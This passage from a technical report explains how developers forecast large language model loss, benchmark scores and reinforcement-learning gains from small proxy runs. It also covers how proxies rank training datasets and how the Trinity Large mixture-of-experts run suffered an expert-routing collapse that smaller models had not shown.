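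Suppose a developer trains three proxies and wants to forecast a target run with 10,000 times the compute of the largest. The figures are invented:

| Run | Compute | Loss | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small proxy | 1 | 4.10 | 2.40 |
| Medium proxy | 100 | 2.90 | 1.20 |
| Large proxy | 10,000 | 2.30 | 0.60 |
| Target (forecast) | 100,000,000 | 1.85 | 0.15 |

The loss falls by 1.20 with the first hundredfold increase in compute and by 0.60 with the next. Under the formula, the excess must therefore halve with every hundredfold increase, so b is log 2 / log 100, or about 0.15. The later falls of 0.30, 0.15 and so on add up to 0.60, so the floor is 2.30 − 0.60 = 1.70. Going from the large proxy to the target takes two more hundredfold increases, so the excess halves twice, from 0.60 to 0.15. With more than three runs, no curve will pass through every point, so a computer searches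 for the values of E, A and b that give the smallest total error.

If the developer estimated b as 0.14 but had everything else right, the forecast would be 1.865. That is less than 1% too high, but a run on the original curve would reach 1.865 with only about half the target's compute. The developer could therefore waste about half the money spent on compute and still see the final loss match the forecast.

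In practice, errors in b and E occur together. If the large proxy had been slightly mistuned and finished at 2.32, the same calculation would give a b of 0.158, a floor of 1.78 and a forecast of 1.90. An error of 0.02 in one proxy's loss would shift the forecast for the target by 0.05. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, saw this in real models. They fitted the law several times to separate sets of 128 runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but the estimates of the floor varied widely.

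Leaving the floor out is worse. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* notes that a fit without a floor predicts too low a loss at very large compute. In the example, a power law with no floor, fitted to the two larger proxies, would predict a loss of 1.45 for the target, which is below the true floor.

### OpenAI's two forecasts

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes fitting this formula to smaller models trained with the same methods. OpenAI used the fit to forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal company code that it had kept out of the training data. It chose to forecast loss because loss is less noisy than other measures. The forecast was made shortly after the run began, without using partial results. OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate, and GPT-4 lies on the fitted curve in the report's graph, but the report gives no percentage error. OpenAI did not disclose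 GPT-4's size, data or compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit.

OpenAI made a separate forecast for HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the fraction of the model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law:

−mean(log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

This works only for problems that even the small models sometimes solve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It forecast GPT-4's result for the third-easiest group very accurately, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

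This is a success, since OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished. But the method has to leave out problems that no small model can solve, which are where a new ability would appear. OpenAI conceded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", citing a task on which GPT-4 reversed a decline seen in earlier models. It planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

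### Later forecasts

König and colleagues cite a forecast that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made in 2024 for a 67-billion-parameter model, using proxies with about a thousandth of the compute. DeepSeek also had to predict the settings for the large run. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that DeepSeek fitted its rules for predicting them to every setting whose loss came within 0.25% of the lowest, because the single best run may have had the lowest loss by chance.

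Marin, an open research project, has published a forecast that outsiders can check more fully, because it has also released the models, the recipe and the data behind its graphs. Its model card, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, describes the Delphi family of models, the largest of which has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Marin registered its forecast in advance, using 300 times less compute than the run itself, and was within 0.2% of the final loss. On the invented curve above, an error of 0.2% would correspond to about 15% of the target's compute.

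Large companies now describe their methods more often than their forecasts. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder" of models with 12 to 78 layers. To test a design change, the company trains models of several sizes with and without it, then uses the power law with a floor to calculate how much compute the old design would need to match the new one. In the invented example, if a change lowered the large proxy's loss from 2.30 to 2.27, the old design would need 1.4 times the compute to reach the same loss. Microsoft AI repeats this at several sizes because the apparent benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as compute grows.

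Meta also described a scaling ladder when it released its Muse Spark model in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that each generation validates the last. Readers can't judge that claim without a forecast to compare with a result.

### What shifts the curve

A fitted curve describes one training recipe, so if the developer changes the recipe before the target run, that run may follow a different curve. Changing the data is the clearest example, as DeepSeek and others have reported. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so a new data mixture has a new loss floor, and the loss may also approach that floor at a different rate.

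The learning-rate schedule matters because developers usually lower the rate towards the end of a run, and the loss then drops. In experiments reported in *ArchSpace* (2026), runs with lower learning rates had lower losses during the long middle phase, but a run with a higher rate had the lowest loss after the final decay. Extrapolating a curve from unfinished runs would therefore have led to the wrong choice of learning rate. Lourie and colleagues found that including the decay reduced the squared error of their extrapolations by 98%.

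Training length is a related problem. The formula with C alone is a simplification of one with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

If the developer divides compute optimally between size and data, this reduces to a power law in compute with b = αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.3, b is 0.15. Developers sometimes train a model for much longer than is compute-optimal, to make it cheaper to run, and such a model is no longer on this curve. The main Qwen3.5 run in *ArchSpace* used about 130 tokens per parameter, while the longest-trained proxy of that size used about 10. The scaling law overestimated the loss of every such run, by about 1% on average.

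All of these runs finished within 1% of the lowest loss, so a forecast with a 1% error was about as uncertain as the entire range of results it might have helped the developer choose between.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) proposes a formula that predicts loss from model size, batch size and the number of training steps. The formula was more accurate than the two-term formula when extrapolated to up to 1,000 times the compute. The extra inputs help because two runs with the same number of tokens can take very different numbers of steps.

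Changing the architecture can alter both the floor and the slope. Lourie and colleagues compared language models with normalisation layers placed before or after each main calculation. Placing them before gave better results at the sizes tested. When the researchers fitted a separate floor to each design, placing the layers after appeared to do better at sizes beyond any they had trained, but this never happened when they assumed a common floor. They could not determine from the small runs whether the designs shared a floor, so the long-range forecast depended on which assumption they made.

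Poor tuning can hide the scaling law. Lourie and colleagues could not fit a usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. The law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate only with 256. Small models need this much tuning because they are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

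Extrapolating from small runs has already led to one expensive mistake. In 2020 an influential study by Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of training data, so developers trained several large models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details that mostly affect small models, including the length of the learning-rate warm-up and whether to count the embedding parameters.

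### Why the right loss can come with the wrong score

Loss can hide a change in a particular ability, partly because it is an average. It can also improve on the correct answer to a test question without changing the test score. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question by picking the option to which it gives the highest probability. A small model gives the correct option 2% and a wrong one 3%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The loss on the correct option falls from 3.9 to 3.2, but the larger model still picks a wrong answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability on wrong options as the reason that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict, since a developer has to forecast it as well as the probability on the correct option.

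Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the pretraining data stays fixed. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have similar abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. A developer can therefore use loss to compare two architectures trained on the same data, but cannot use it to tell in advance what abilities a new, lower loss will bring. The relationship does not hold when the training data differs.

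In *ArchSpace*, the recipe with the lowest loss was not the one with the best combined benchmark score.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

The share of tasks with predictable score trends depends heavily on which tasks researchers include. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to fit or showed no trend. Some trends also depended on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell as loss improved in one group's models but followed a clean curve in another's. The groups' experiments differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

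Researchers at Apple were more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

For instance, if accuracy is 50%, multiplying compute by enough to halve the left-hand side raises accuracy to 71%, and multiplying it by the same factor again raises accuracy to 84%. The researchers fitted this relationship to 12 benchmarks and forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Forecasting loss first and then converting it into a score was less accurate because the errors of the two steps compounded.

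The 6.7-fold extrapolation is much smaller than OpenAI's 1,000-fold one, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Forecasting was harder for the Delphi models, whose GSM8K scores stay close to zero until about 10²² operations. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary curve to the models with up to 10²⁰ operations. Its forecast for the largest model was 13 points below the actual score of 25.9%. Adding models with up to 10²² operations, a tenth of the largest model's compute, only reduced the error to 12 points.

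They make the test easier by giving each model a controlled amount of help, so that small models score above zero. The help can be the beginning of a worked solution, a solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model's influence on each token. The researchers fit one S-shaped surface to accuracy as a function of compute and help, then use it to forecast a large model's accuracy with no help. With a stronger model providing the help, the forecast from the same small Delphi models was within 3 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

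This is the most promising answer so far to the problem of scores near zero, and it could in principle warn of a dangerous ability before any model has it. But it assumes that a given amount of help is worth the same multiple of compute at every size, which the researchers found more reasonable for some models than others. It also requires knowing which ability to test and having a correct solution or a stronger model available. The main results leave out families in which every model scored zero, so they are weak evidence about how often the method would raise a false alarm.

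### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a checker marks the attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The usual measure is the pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

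R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If the pass rate starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1, the model reaches 45% at C_mid, 50% at twice that compute and 55% at five times that compute.

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) and extended it to 100,000. The rest of the run followed the forecast closely. But the forecast only doubled the GPU-hours within a single run, so it used data from the same model whose performance it predicted. They left laws that span different model sizes to future work.

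The curves were still useful for choosing a recipe, because some methods that led early had lower ceilings. Small batches, for example, did better at first and then fell behind. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% with the researchers' original recipe, but made little difference to the same model with their improved recipe. Ceilings from three repeats of the improved recipe varied by about 2 percentage points.

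Later work has made the ceiling less certain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an S-shaped curve and one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute both fit its runs well. Only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling, so runs of that length cannot show whether one exists. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly concludes that only very long runs can identify the ceiling reliably. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) treats fitted curves as a supplement to long runs, not a replacement.

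Pretraining loss may help relate small models to large ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that models with lower pretraining loss performed better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that this relationship became more regular with more reinforcement learning. A good forecast of pretraining loss could therefore help predict how well the finished model will perform, at least when the rest of the recipe stays the same.

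The longest tested extrapolations come from games. Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind predicted good settings for runs with 10 times the compute, and performance for runs with 100 times the compute. The average game score did not extrapolate well, so they had to replace it with a rating based on how often one trained agent outscored another. Even with this rating, the best model size in one game, Craftax, rose overall with compute but not steadily. They argue from this that scaling laws need not exist for every reinforcement-learning environment.

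## Choosing training data with small models

Changing the training data shifts the scaling curve, so a forecast made with one dataset may not hold for another. But to choose between datasets, a developer only needs to know which will give the better large model. Predictions from small models can be wrong about every loss and still lead to the right choice, as long as they rank the datasets correctly.

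### Identical settings, then a change of team

When a data team ranks datasets with proxy models, it normally trains every proxy with the same settings so that only the data differs between runs. But another team later tunes the large model's settings to suit the chosen dataset, so they will differ from the settings used to rank the datasets.

L(D, λ) is the validation loss of a model trained on dataset D with settings λ. The data team fixes the settings at λ₀ and picks the dataset with the lowest L(D, λ₀). The company wants the dataset with the lowest loss after tuning, which is the minimum of L(D, λ) over all λ. If the best settings depend on the dataset, the two choices can differ even when the model stays the same size.

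Wang and colleagues tested this practice on 23 data recipes, or ways of selecting and mixing text:

- ten mixtures from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources
- three widely used web datasets
- six mixtures of web text that a quality filter had scored higher or lower
- four versions of DCLM, one of the three web datasets, with stricter rules for removing repetitive text

The proxies had 70 million or 125 million parameters and came from three model families, GPT-2, Pythia and OPT. The targets had 774 million and 1 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the target separately for each dataset, searching over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three weight-decay settings, and judged the proxies against the tuned results. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

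Sometimes a small change in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two datasets. Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a stricter version of it, at two similar learning rates, both close to the best. At the lower rate, DCLM gave the lower validation loss and the higher average score on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better. They think DCLM's looser rules favour smaller learning rates.

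The quality-filter mixtures show how much such a mistake can raise the loss. At a learning rate of 0.003, the best 1-billion-parameter model was trained on a mixture with 70% higher-scoring text. When the researchers tuned the learning rate for each mixture, the mixture with 50% was best, and the 70% mixture's loss was more than 0.05 higher.

### Why the learning rate can change the order

Wang and colleagues explain the reversals by looking at a single training step. If the step uses dataset D and learning rate η, the validation loss changes by approximately:

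ΔL ≈ −η·a + ½·η²·b

Here a = ∇L_val · ∇L_D measures how well the direction that reduces the loss on D matches the direction that reduces the validation loss. In the second-order term, b = ∇L_Dᵀ H ∇L_D measures how sharply the validation loss curves upwards along the step, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first-order term but quadruples the second-order term.

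Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 400, while dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 100. These figures are invented:

| Learning rate | Fall in loss with A (thousandths) | Fall in loss with B (thousandths) | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.098 | 0.080 | A |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
| 0.002 | 1.20 | 1.40 | B |

Dataset A matches the validation text better, but the loss curves more sharply along its training steps. The ranking of the datasets changes at the learning rate where these two effects balance, which is 2 × (1 − 0.8) / (400 − 100), or about 0.0013.

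Real training takes thousands of steps, usually with Adam, so this is only a sketch of the mechanism. The researchers also have more direct evidence. They added up *a* over the first 2,000 steps of each proxy run, ranked the datasets by the total, and compared this ranking with the one from the tuned large models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.88, even at high learning rates where the correlation for the proxies' actual losses fell below 0.4. The proxies' gradients therefore still contained most of the information needed to rank the datasets.

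### A very small learning rate

Wang and colleagues recommend training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 0.000001 and 0.00001, because the second-order term shrinks faster than the first-order term as the learning rate falls. The resulting models are badly undertrained, but the data team only needs to rank them.

At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies and the tuned 774-million-parameter target was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three proxy families, and it exceeded 0.95 between a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 proxy and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia target. If the losses follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs of datasets are in the right order, and 0.95 means about 90%. Even at the lower rates, a proxy could therefore misorder about 25 of the 253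 pairs. At standard rates, choosing a dataset from the top of the proxy ranking could make the target's loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset would.

A version of the result can also be proved for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the second layer. If two datasets differ in the best validation loss that an infinitely wide network could reach, a finite network will rank them in the same order, on average, provided it is wide enough and trains for long enough at a small enough learning rate. The proof bounds the errors caused by limited width, unfinished training and random batches. If these errors together move each dataset's loss by at most a third of the gap between the datasets, the order can't change.

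The theorem supports the practical method less than it may seem to. It assumes a learning rate small enough to limit noise but large enough for training to nearly finish, whereas the language-model proxies stop long before that. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

The largest models in those experiments had 1 billion parameters, about a thousandth of the largest disclosed model sizes, and the main measure was validation loss on the Pile. At a tiny learning rate, a proxy mostly measures how closely a dataset resembles the validation text, so the quality of the ranking depends on how well that text was chosen. Low learning rates also improved the rankings on most of the benchmarks, but multiple-choice scores from models this small are weak evidence of how a frontier model would reason.

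### How often small models pick the better dataset

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of data rankings, *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. They define decision accuracy as the share of dataset pairs that the small models rank in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models. Guessing would score 50%. Models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model, scored about 80% based on their average results across ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

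That leaves one pair in five in the wrong order, though the datasets in some of those pairs may be almost equally good. Wang and colleagues object that the test trained its target models with the same settings on every dataset, so the correct order might change if the settings were tuned for each dataset. A company therefore can't infer from the 80% figure how often its data team would choose correctly.

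Accuracy also depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better dataset with 100,000 times less compute than the target used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no predictions did much better than guessing except those from partly trained versions of the target. On two programming tests, decision accuracy rose from near chance to 80% when the researchers scored small models by the probability the models gave to a correct answer. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

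The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes, and none beat simply ranking the datasets at one size for the same compute. This is surprising because a ranking at one size cannot show a crossover, in which one dataset overtakes another as models grow. The fitted trends often crossed, but real crossovers were hard to distinguish from noise.

A better measure can make very small models more useful. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave the small *DataDecide* models worked solutions written by a much larger model. They counted how often the next token was among the small model's five most likely guesses, giving more weight to common tokens. This raised decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. But this measure was the best of 80 tested on the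 same datasets, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

With more ordinary measures, a proxy can be too small. *Olmix* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.896 between 30-million-parameter proxies and 1-billion-parameter targets, but only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters.

### When the best data changes with scale

Many methods for choosing a data mixture depend on what *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls rank invariance, the assumption that the ranking of mixtures stays roughly the same as models grow. *Domain2Vec* (2025) supports this assumption for mixtures of two datasets. Their ranking hardly changed between models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, though it did change with the validation text.

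Other work finds that the best mixture changes with model size. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best share of knowledge-rich text rises as models grow, while the shares of mathematics and code fall. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a mixture recalculated for a 700-million-parameter model beat the best mixture for a 200-million-parameter model. These findings are compatible with *Domain2Vec*, because a few widely spaced mixtures can keep the same ranking across model sizes while the exact optimum moves between them.

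The best amount of filtering also changes with scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which draws on more than 500 models, recommends keeping the top 3% of web text for a training run of 10²⁰ operations and, by extrapolation, the top 30% for one of 10²³. A developer who copied the small model's filter would discard most of the text that the large model could use.

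*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. The study trained models on each version, repeating the text many times. The unfiltered text gave the worst results of the six with little compute but the best with enough compute, provided that the model had at least 330 million parameters. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign that it would ever do better when trained on the unfiltered text than on four of the filtered versions.

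This reversal is unlikely to affect a frontier run soon. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a real web collection of 240 trillion tokens, not filtering might become the best choice at about 10³⁰ operations, ten million times the compute of Marin's largest Delphi run. They caution that text designed to do harm could behave differently from the ordinary junk they tested.

Repetition can distort a comparison at a single model size. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent text and plans a run of 10 billion tokens, 20% of them from that source. The model will read that text 20 times. A proxy run with a sixteenth of the tokens reads it only 1.25 times, so the developer doesn't see the diminishing returns from repetition and chooses too large a share. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) also cut the scarce dataset to a sixteenth of its size, which restores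 the 20 readings. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of Wikipedia articles and web text, this reduced the error in the chosen share from 85 percentage points to 10.

Controlling repetition helps most when a developer can train at only one short run length. Extrapolating from two run lengths without controlling repetition gave an error of 9 points but used 19% of the target's token budget. But for a 30-million-parameter model, controlling repetition in a single short run increased the error from 25 points to 55.

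### Varying one factor at a time

A chemist who first finds the best temperature at one stirring speed, then the best stirring speed at that temperature, can miss a better combination. For the same reason, ICH does not accept separately established ranges as a design space. AI companies make this mistake when the data team chooses the data at fixed training settings and the training team then tunes the settings on that data. In the quality-filter example, a data team working at a learning rate of 0.003 would choose the 70% mixture. Even if the training team then found the best learning rate for that mixture, it would not discover that the rejected 50% mixture could have done better.

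The drug industry handles this problem by varying the factors together. Testing 23 datasets at six learning rates each would take 138 proxy runs instead of 23. Wang and colleagues think developers should eventually optimise data and settings jointly, and offer a tiny learning rate for the proxy runs as a stopgap. This makes the interaction between data and learning rate small enough to ignore when ranking datasets, but doesn't measure it, so the training team still has to find a learning rate for the chosen data. Even the 138 runs would cover only one model size and one run length, and the best filter and the best share of scarce text can change with both.

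## Trinity Large: training failures the smaller models had not shown

A target run can break down even when the developer has used proxies to choose good data and settings. By 2023, several teams had reported that large models became unstable during training at settings that had worked on smaller ones, but few researchers had the resources to study the problem at that size. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced two of these instabilities in small models by training them at unusually high learning rates. The remedies that other teams had used on large models also worked on the small ones.

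### A breakdown predicted in advance

One of these instabilities arises in attention, which compares a query with a key, each a list of *d* numbers. The result is called an attention logit. The model converts the logits into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to *e* raised to the power of its logit.

Very large logits push these weights close to 0 or 1. Suppose the model is dividing its attention between two tokens. If their logits differ by 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If they differ by 10, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005. The gradient for the logits is proportional to the product of the two weights, which falls from about 0.2 to about 0.00005. With the larger difference, the model attends almost entirely to one token, and the gradient is too small for training to readily change this.

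Wortsman and colleagues recorded the largest attention logit 2,000 steps into runs of 100,000 steps. Every run in which it exceeded about 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve to the largest logit against model size. At a rate of 0.01, the curve predicted that the next model, with 4.8 billion parameters, would exceed that level. When they trained the model, its largest logit was close to the prediction and the run diverged.

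The threshold came from runs that had already failed, so the researchers also looked for a way to find it without a failed run. They forced large logits on a model with 10 million parameters. Its loss got worse when the logits reached about 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention. A developer could therefore use one very small model to estimate roughly how large logits can get before they become dangerous.

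Normalising the queries and keys prevents this instability and allowed a 1.2-billion-parameter model to train at a learning rate of 0.3. muP kept the best learning rate steady in these experiments, but normalisation was still needed at high rates.

The researchers then looked for problems that no one had documented. They noticed that gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and were approaching 0.00000001. Adam divides the gradient by a number, and adds a constant of that size to the number to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradient is as small as the constant, the step is only about half as long as intended. Reducing the constant lowered the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model. In both cases, as with thermal runaway, a quantity measurable in small runs moved steadily towards a known limit.

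### Routing tokens to experts

Arcee AI had more trouble with Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion for each token. Arcee had first trained Trinity Nano, with 6 billion parameters, and Trinity Mini, with 26 billion. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, February 2026), the smaller models were meant to be useful in themselves and to validate the data pipeline, architecture, training recipe and infrastructure for the large one. Both finished training without a loss spike.

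In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the experts with the highest scores. Without correction, the distribution of tokens tends to become uneven, because an expert that receives more tokens gets more training, which makes the router more likely to choose it again. Experts that receive few tokens learn little.

A common remedy is to add a bias to each expert's score when the router makes its selection. After every training step, the program adjusts the bias of expert *i* as follows:

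b (new) = b + γ·sign(n̄ − nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens the expert received, n̄ is the average across experts, and γ is a small fixed amount. The expert's bias goes down by γ if it is overloaded and up by γ if it is underused, whatever the size of the imbalance.

Arcee monitored the imbalance with MaxVio, the busiest expert's load minus the average load, divided by the average load. In Trinity Large, the average expert receives one token in 64. If the busiest expert received one in 16, MaxVio would be 3.

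### The collapse and the six changes

In the first few Trinity Large runs, the loss fell as expected and tokens were spread fairly evenly across the experts. Later the routing drifted. MaxVio stayed stable for a time and then climbed suddenly as experts collapsed, and both the loss and the evaluation scores stopped improving.

Arcee first tried targeted fixes. It lowered the learning rate, removed weight decay from the normalisation layers, and increased a constant that makes normalisation less sensitive to small numerical errors. Each helped for a while, but the collapse returned. Because time was short, the company then made six changes at once:

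- a new rule for adjusting the biases, called SMEBU
- 16-bit numbers in place of an 8-bit format in the main matrix calculations
- z-loss, a penalty that keeps the scores for possible next tokens from drifting
- a small penalty for uneven use of experts within a sequence of text
- six ordinary layers before the first mixture-of-experts layer, instead of three
- a mask that stops tokens from attending to unrelated documents in the same sequence

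The experts then stayed balanced for the rest of the run, and the loss fell smoothly over 17 trillion tokens. Sirovatka and colleagues say they had no time for the controlled experiments that would show which changes mattered. Removing each change in turn would have taken six more runs, each long enough for the collapse to appear. Testing every combination would have taken 64 runs in total.

The z-loss, one of the six, cannot have been the initial fix, because a bug had set its weight to zero when the run began. Arcee discovered this while the largest logit was still growing and turned the z-loss on partway through training, at a hundredth of the planned weight because larger values destabilised the model. The growth then stopped. Arcee was tracking the logit, so it dealt with this second problem before it ruined the run.

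### Size was not the only change

It would be natural to conclude that the collapse was an effect of size, since Nano and Mini had trained without trouble. But Arcee had changed much else in the recipe. The table gives the final configurations:

| | Nano | Mini | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 6 billion | 26 billion | 400 billion |
| Layers | 56 | 32 | 60 |
| Width | 1,024 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
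| Experts per layer | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Sequence length in tokens | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Tokens per batch at the start | 17 million | 17 million | 101 million |
| Ordinary layers at the start | 2 | 2 | 6 (3 in the failed runs) |

Arcee doubled the number of experts in Trinity Large and halved the number used for each token, so the average expert processed one in 64 tokens instead of one in 16. It used fewer, larger experts per token to make the model run faster. Arcee also doubled the sequence length, changed the data mixture and trained on new hardware.

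The comparison makes a few explanations less likely. Nano was almost as deep as Large, so depth alone is probably not the cause. All three models used the same optimizer, Muon. Nano and Mini each trained on 10 trillion tokens, so a slow drift at their own settings would have had plenty of time to appear.

A more informative proxy would have had Mini's width and depth but 256 experts, four of them active, and sequences of 8,192 tokens. If that model had collapsed, Arcee would have known the new recipe was at fault and could have tested remedies at a small fraction of the cost. If it had trained normally, size would have become the more likely cause. Arcee does not report such a run. In ICH's terms, the company left the region its small-scale work had explored while also scaling up, so the failure is weak evidence that a recipe proven on small models stops working at 400 billion parameters.

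### Do fixed-size corrections cause the collapse?

Sirovatka and colleagues suspect the rule for adjusting the biases. If the step size γ is 0.001 and the ideal bias for an expert is 0.0104, the bias rises to 0.010, overshoots to 0.011, returns to 0.010 and never settles. The combined size of these movements in a layer is γ times the square root of the number of experts, so going from 128 experts to 256 makes it 41% larger.

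SMEBU replaces the fixed correction with one that shrinks as the load approaches the average:

step = λ·tanh(κ·(n̄ − nᵢ)/n̄)

The tanh function is nearly proportional to small inputs but never exceeds 1. With Arcee's values, λ = 0.0005 and κ = 2, SMEBU lowers an expert's bias by about 0.0001 if it has 10% too many tokens, and by about 0.0005 if it has twice its share. SMEBU also averages recent corrections to smooth out noise. A version without the upper limit balanced the experts faster at first but became unstable later.

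The hypothesis is plausible but has little direct support. Arcee had tested SMEBU only briefly, at very small scale, before using it in the combined repair. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, cites a proof that the fixed-size rule brings every expert to within E − 1 tokens of its fair share, where E is the number of experts, if the router's scores don't change and γ is small enough. For Trinity Large that would be 255 tokens out of a fair share of about 1.6 million per step, which is negligible. Oscillation could therefore do serious harm only if γ was too large or if the router's scores changed in response to it. The scores change throughout real training, so the proof does not refute Arcee's explanation.

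The developers of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, had similar doubts about fixed corrections. Hernanz reports that they found that a fixed step either adapts slowly or oscillates, so they calculate the biases from the router's recent scores instead.

*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) describes a simplified router with two experts, which suggests why Arcee's single fixes might have come too late. In this router, the same built-in advantage for one expert can produce different loads depending on what happened earlier. Once an expert has gained a lasting lead, slightly reducing its advantage doesn't restore the balance. A real model has far more experts and layers, so this is only a possible explanation for what happened in Trinity.

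### Measurements that might have given a warning

MaxVio stayed stable until the experts were already collapsing, so it gave Arcee little warning. The biases might have been more informative. They push the loads towards equality even when the router's scores favour some experts, so the loads can look healthy while the corrections grow. Hernanz measures the size of these corrections as the span, the largest bias in a layer minus the smallest. Arcee has not published its biases, so no one outside the company can check whether the span rose before the collapse.

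Hernanz found that the load on experts can become unbalanced even in very small models. In models that used 55 million and 108 million parameters per token, training with Muon instead of AdamW roughly doubled the span in the first mixture-of-experts layer. Other layers changed much less. Soon after the learning rate's warm-up, the busiest expert in that layer averaged four to seven times its fair share of tokens. The layer's inputs had become similar, so the router scored the experts in much the same way for every token. In the smaller model, halving Muon's learning rate removed about three quarters of the increase in span and slightly improved the loss.

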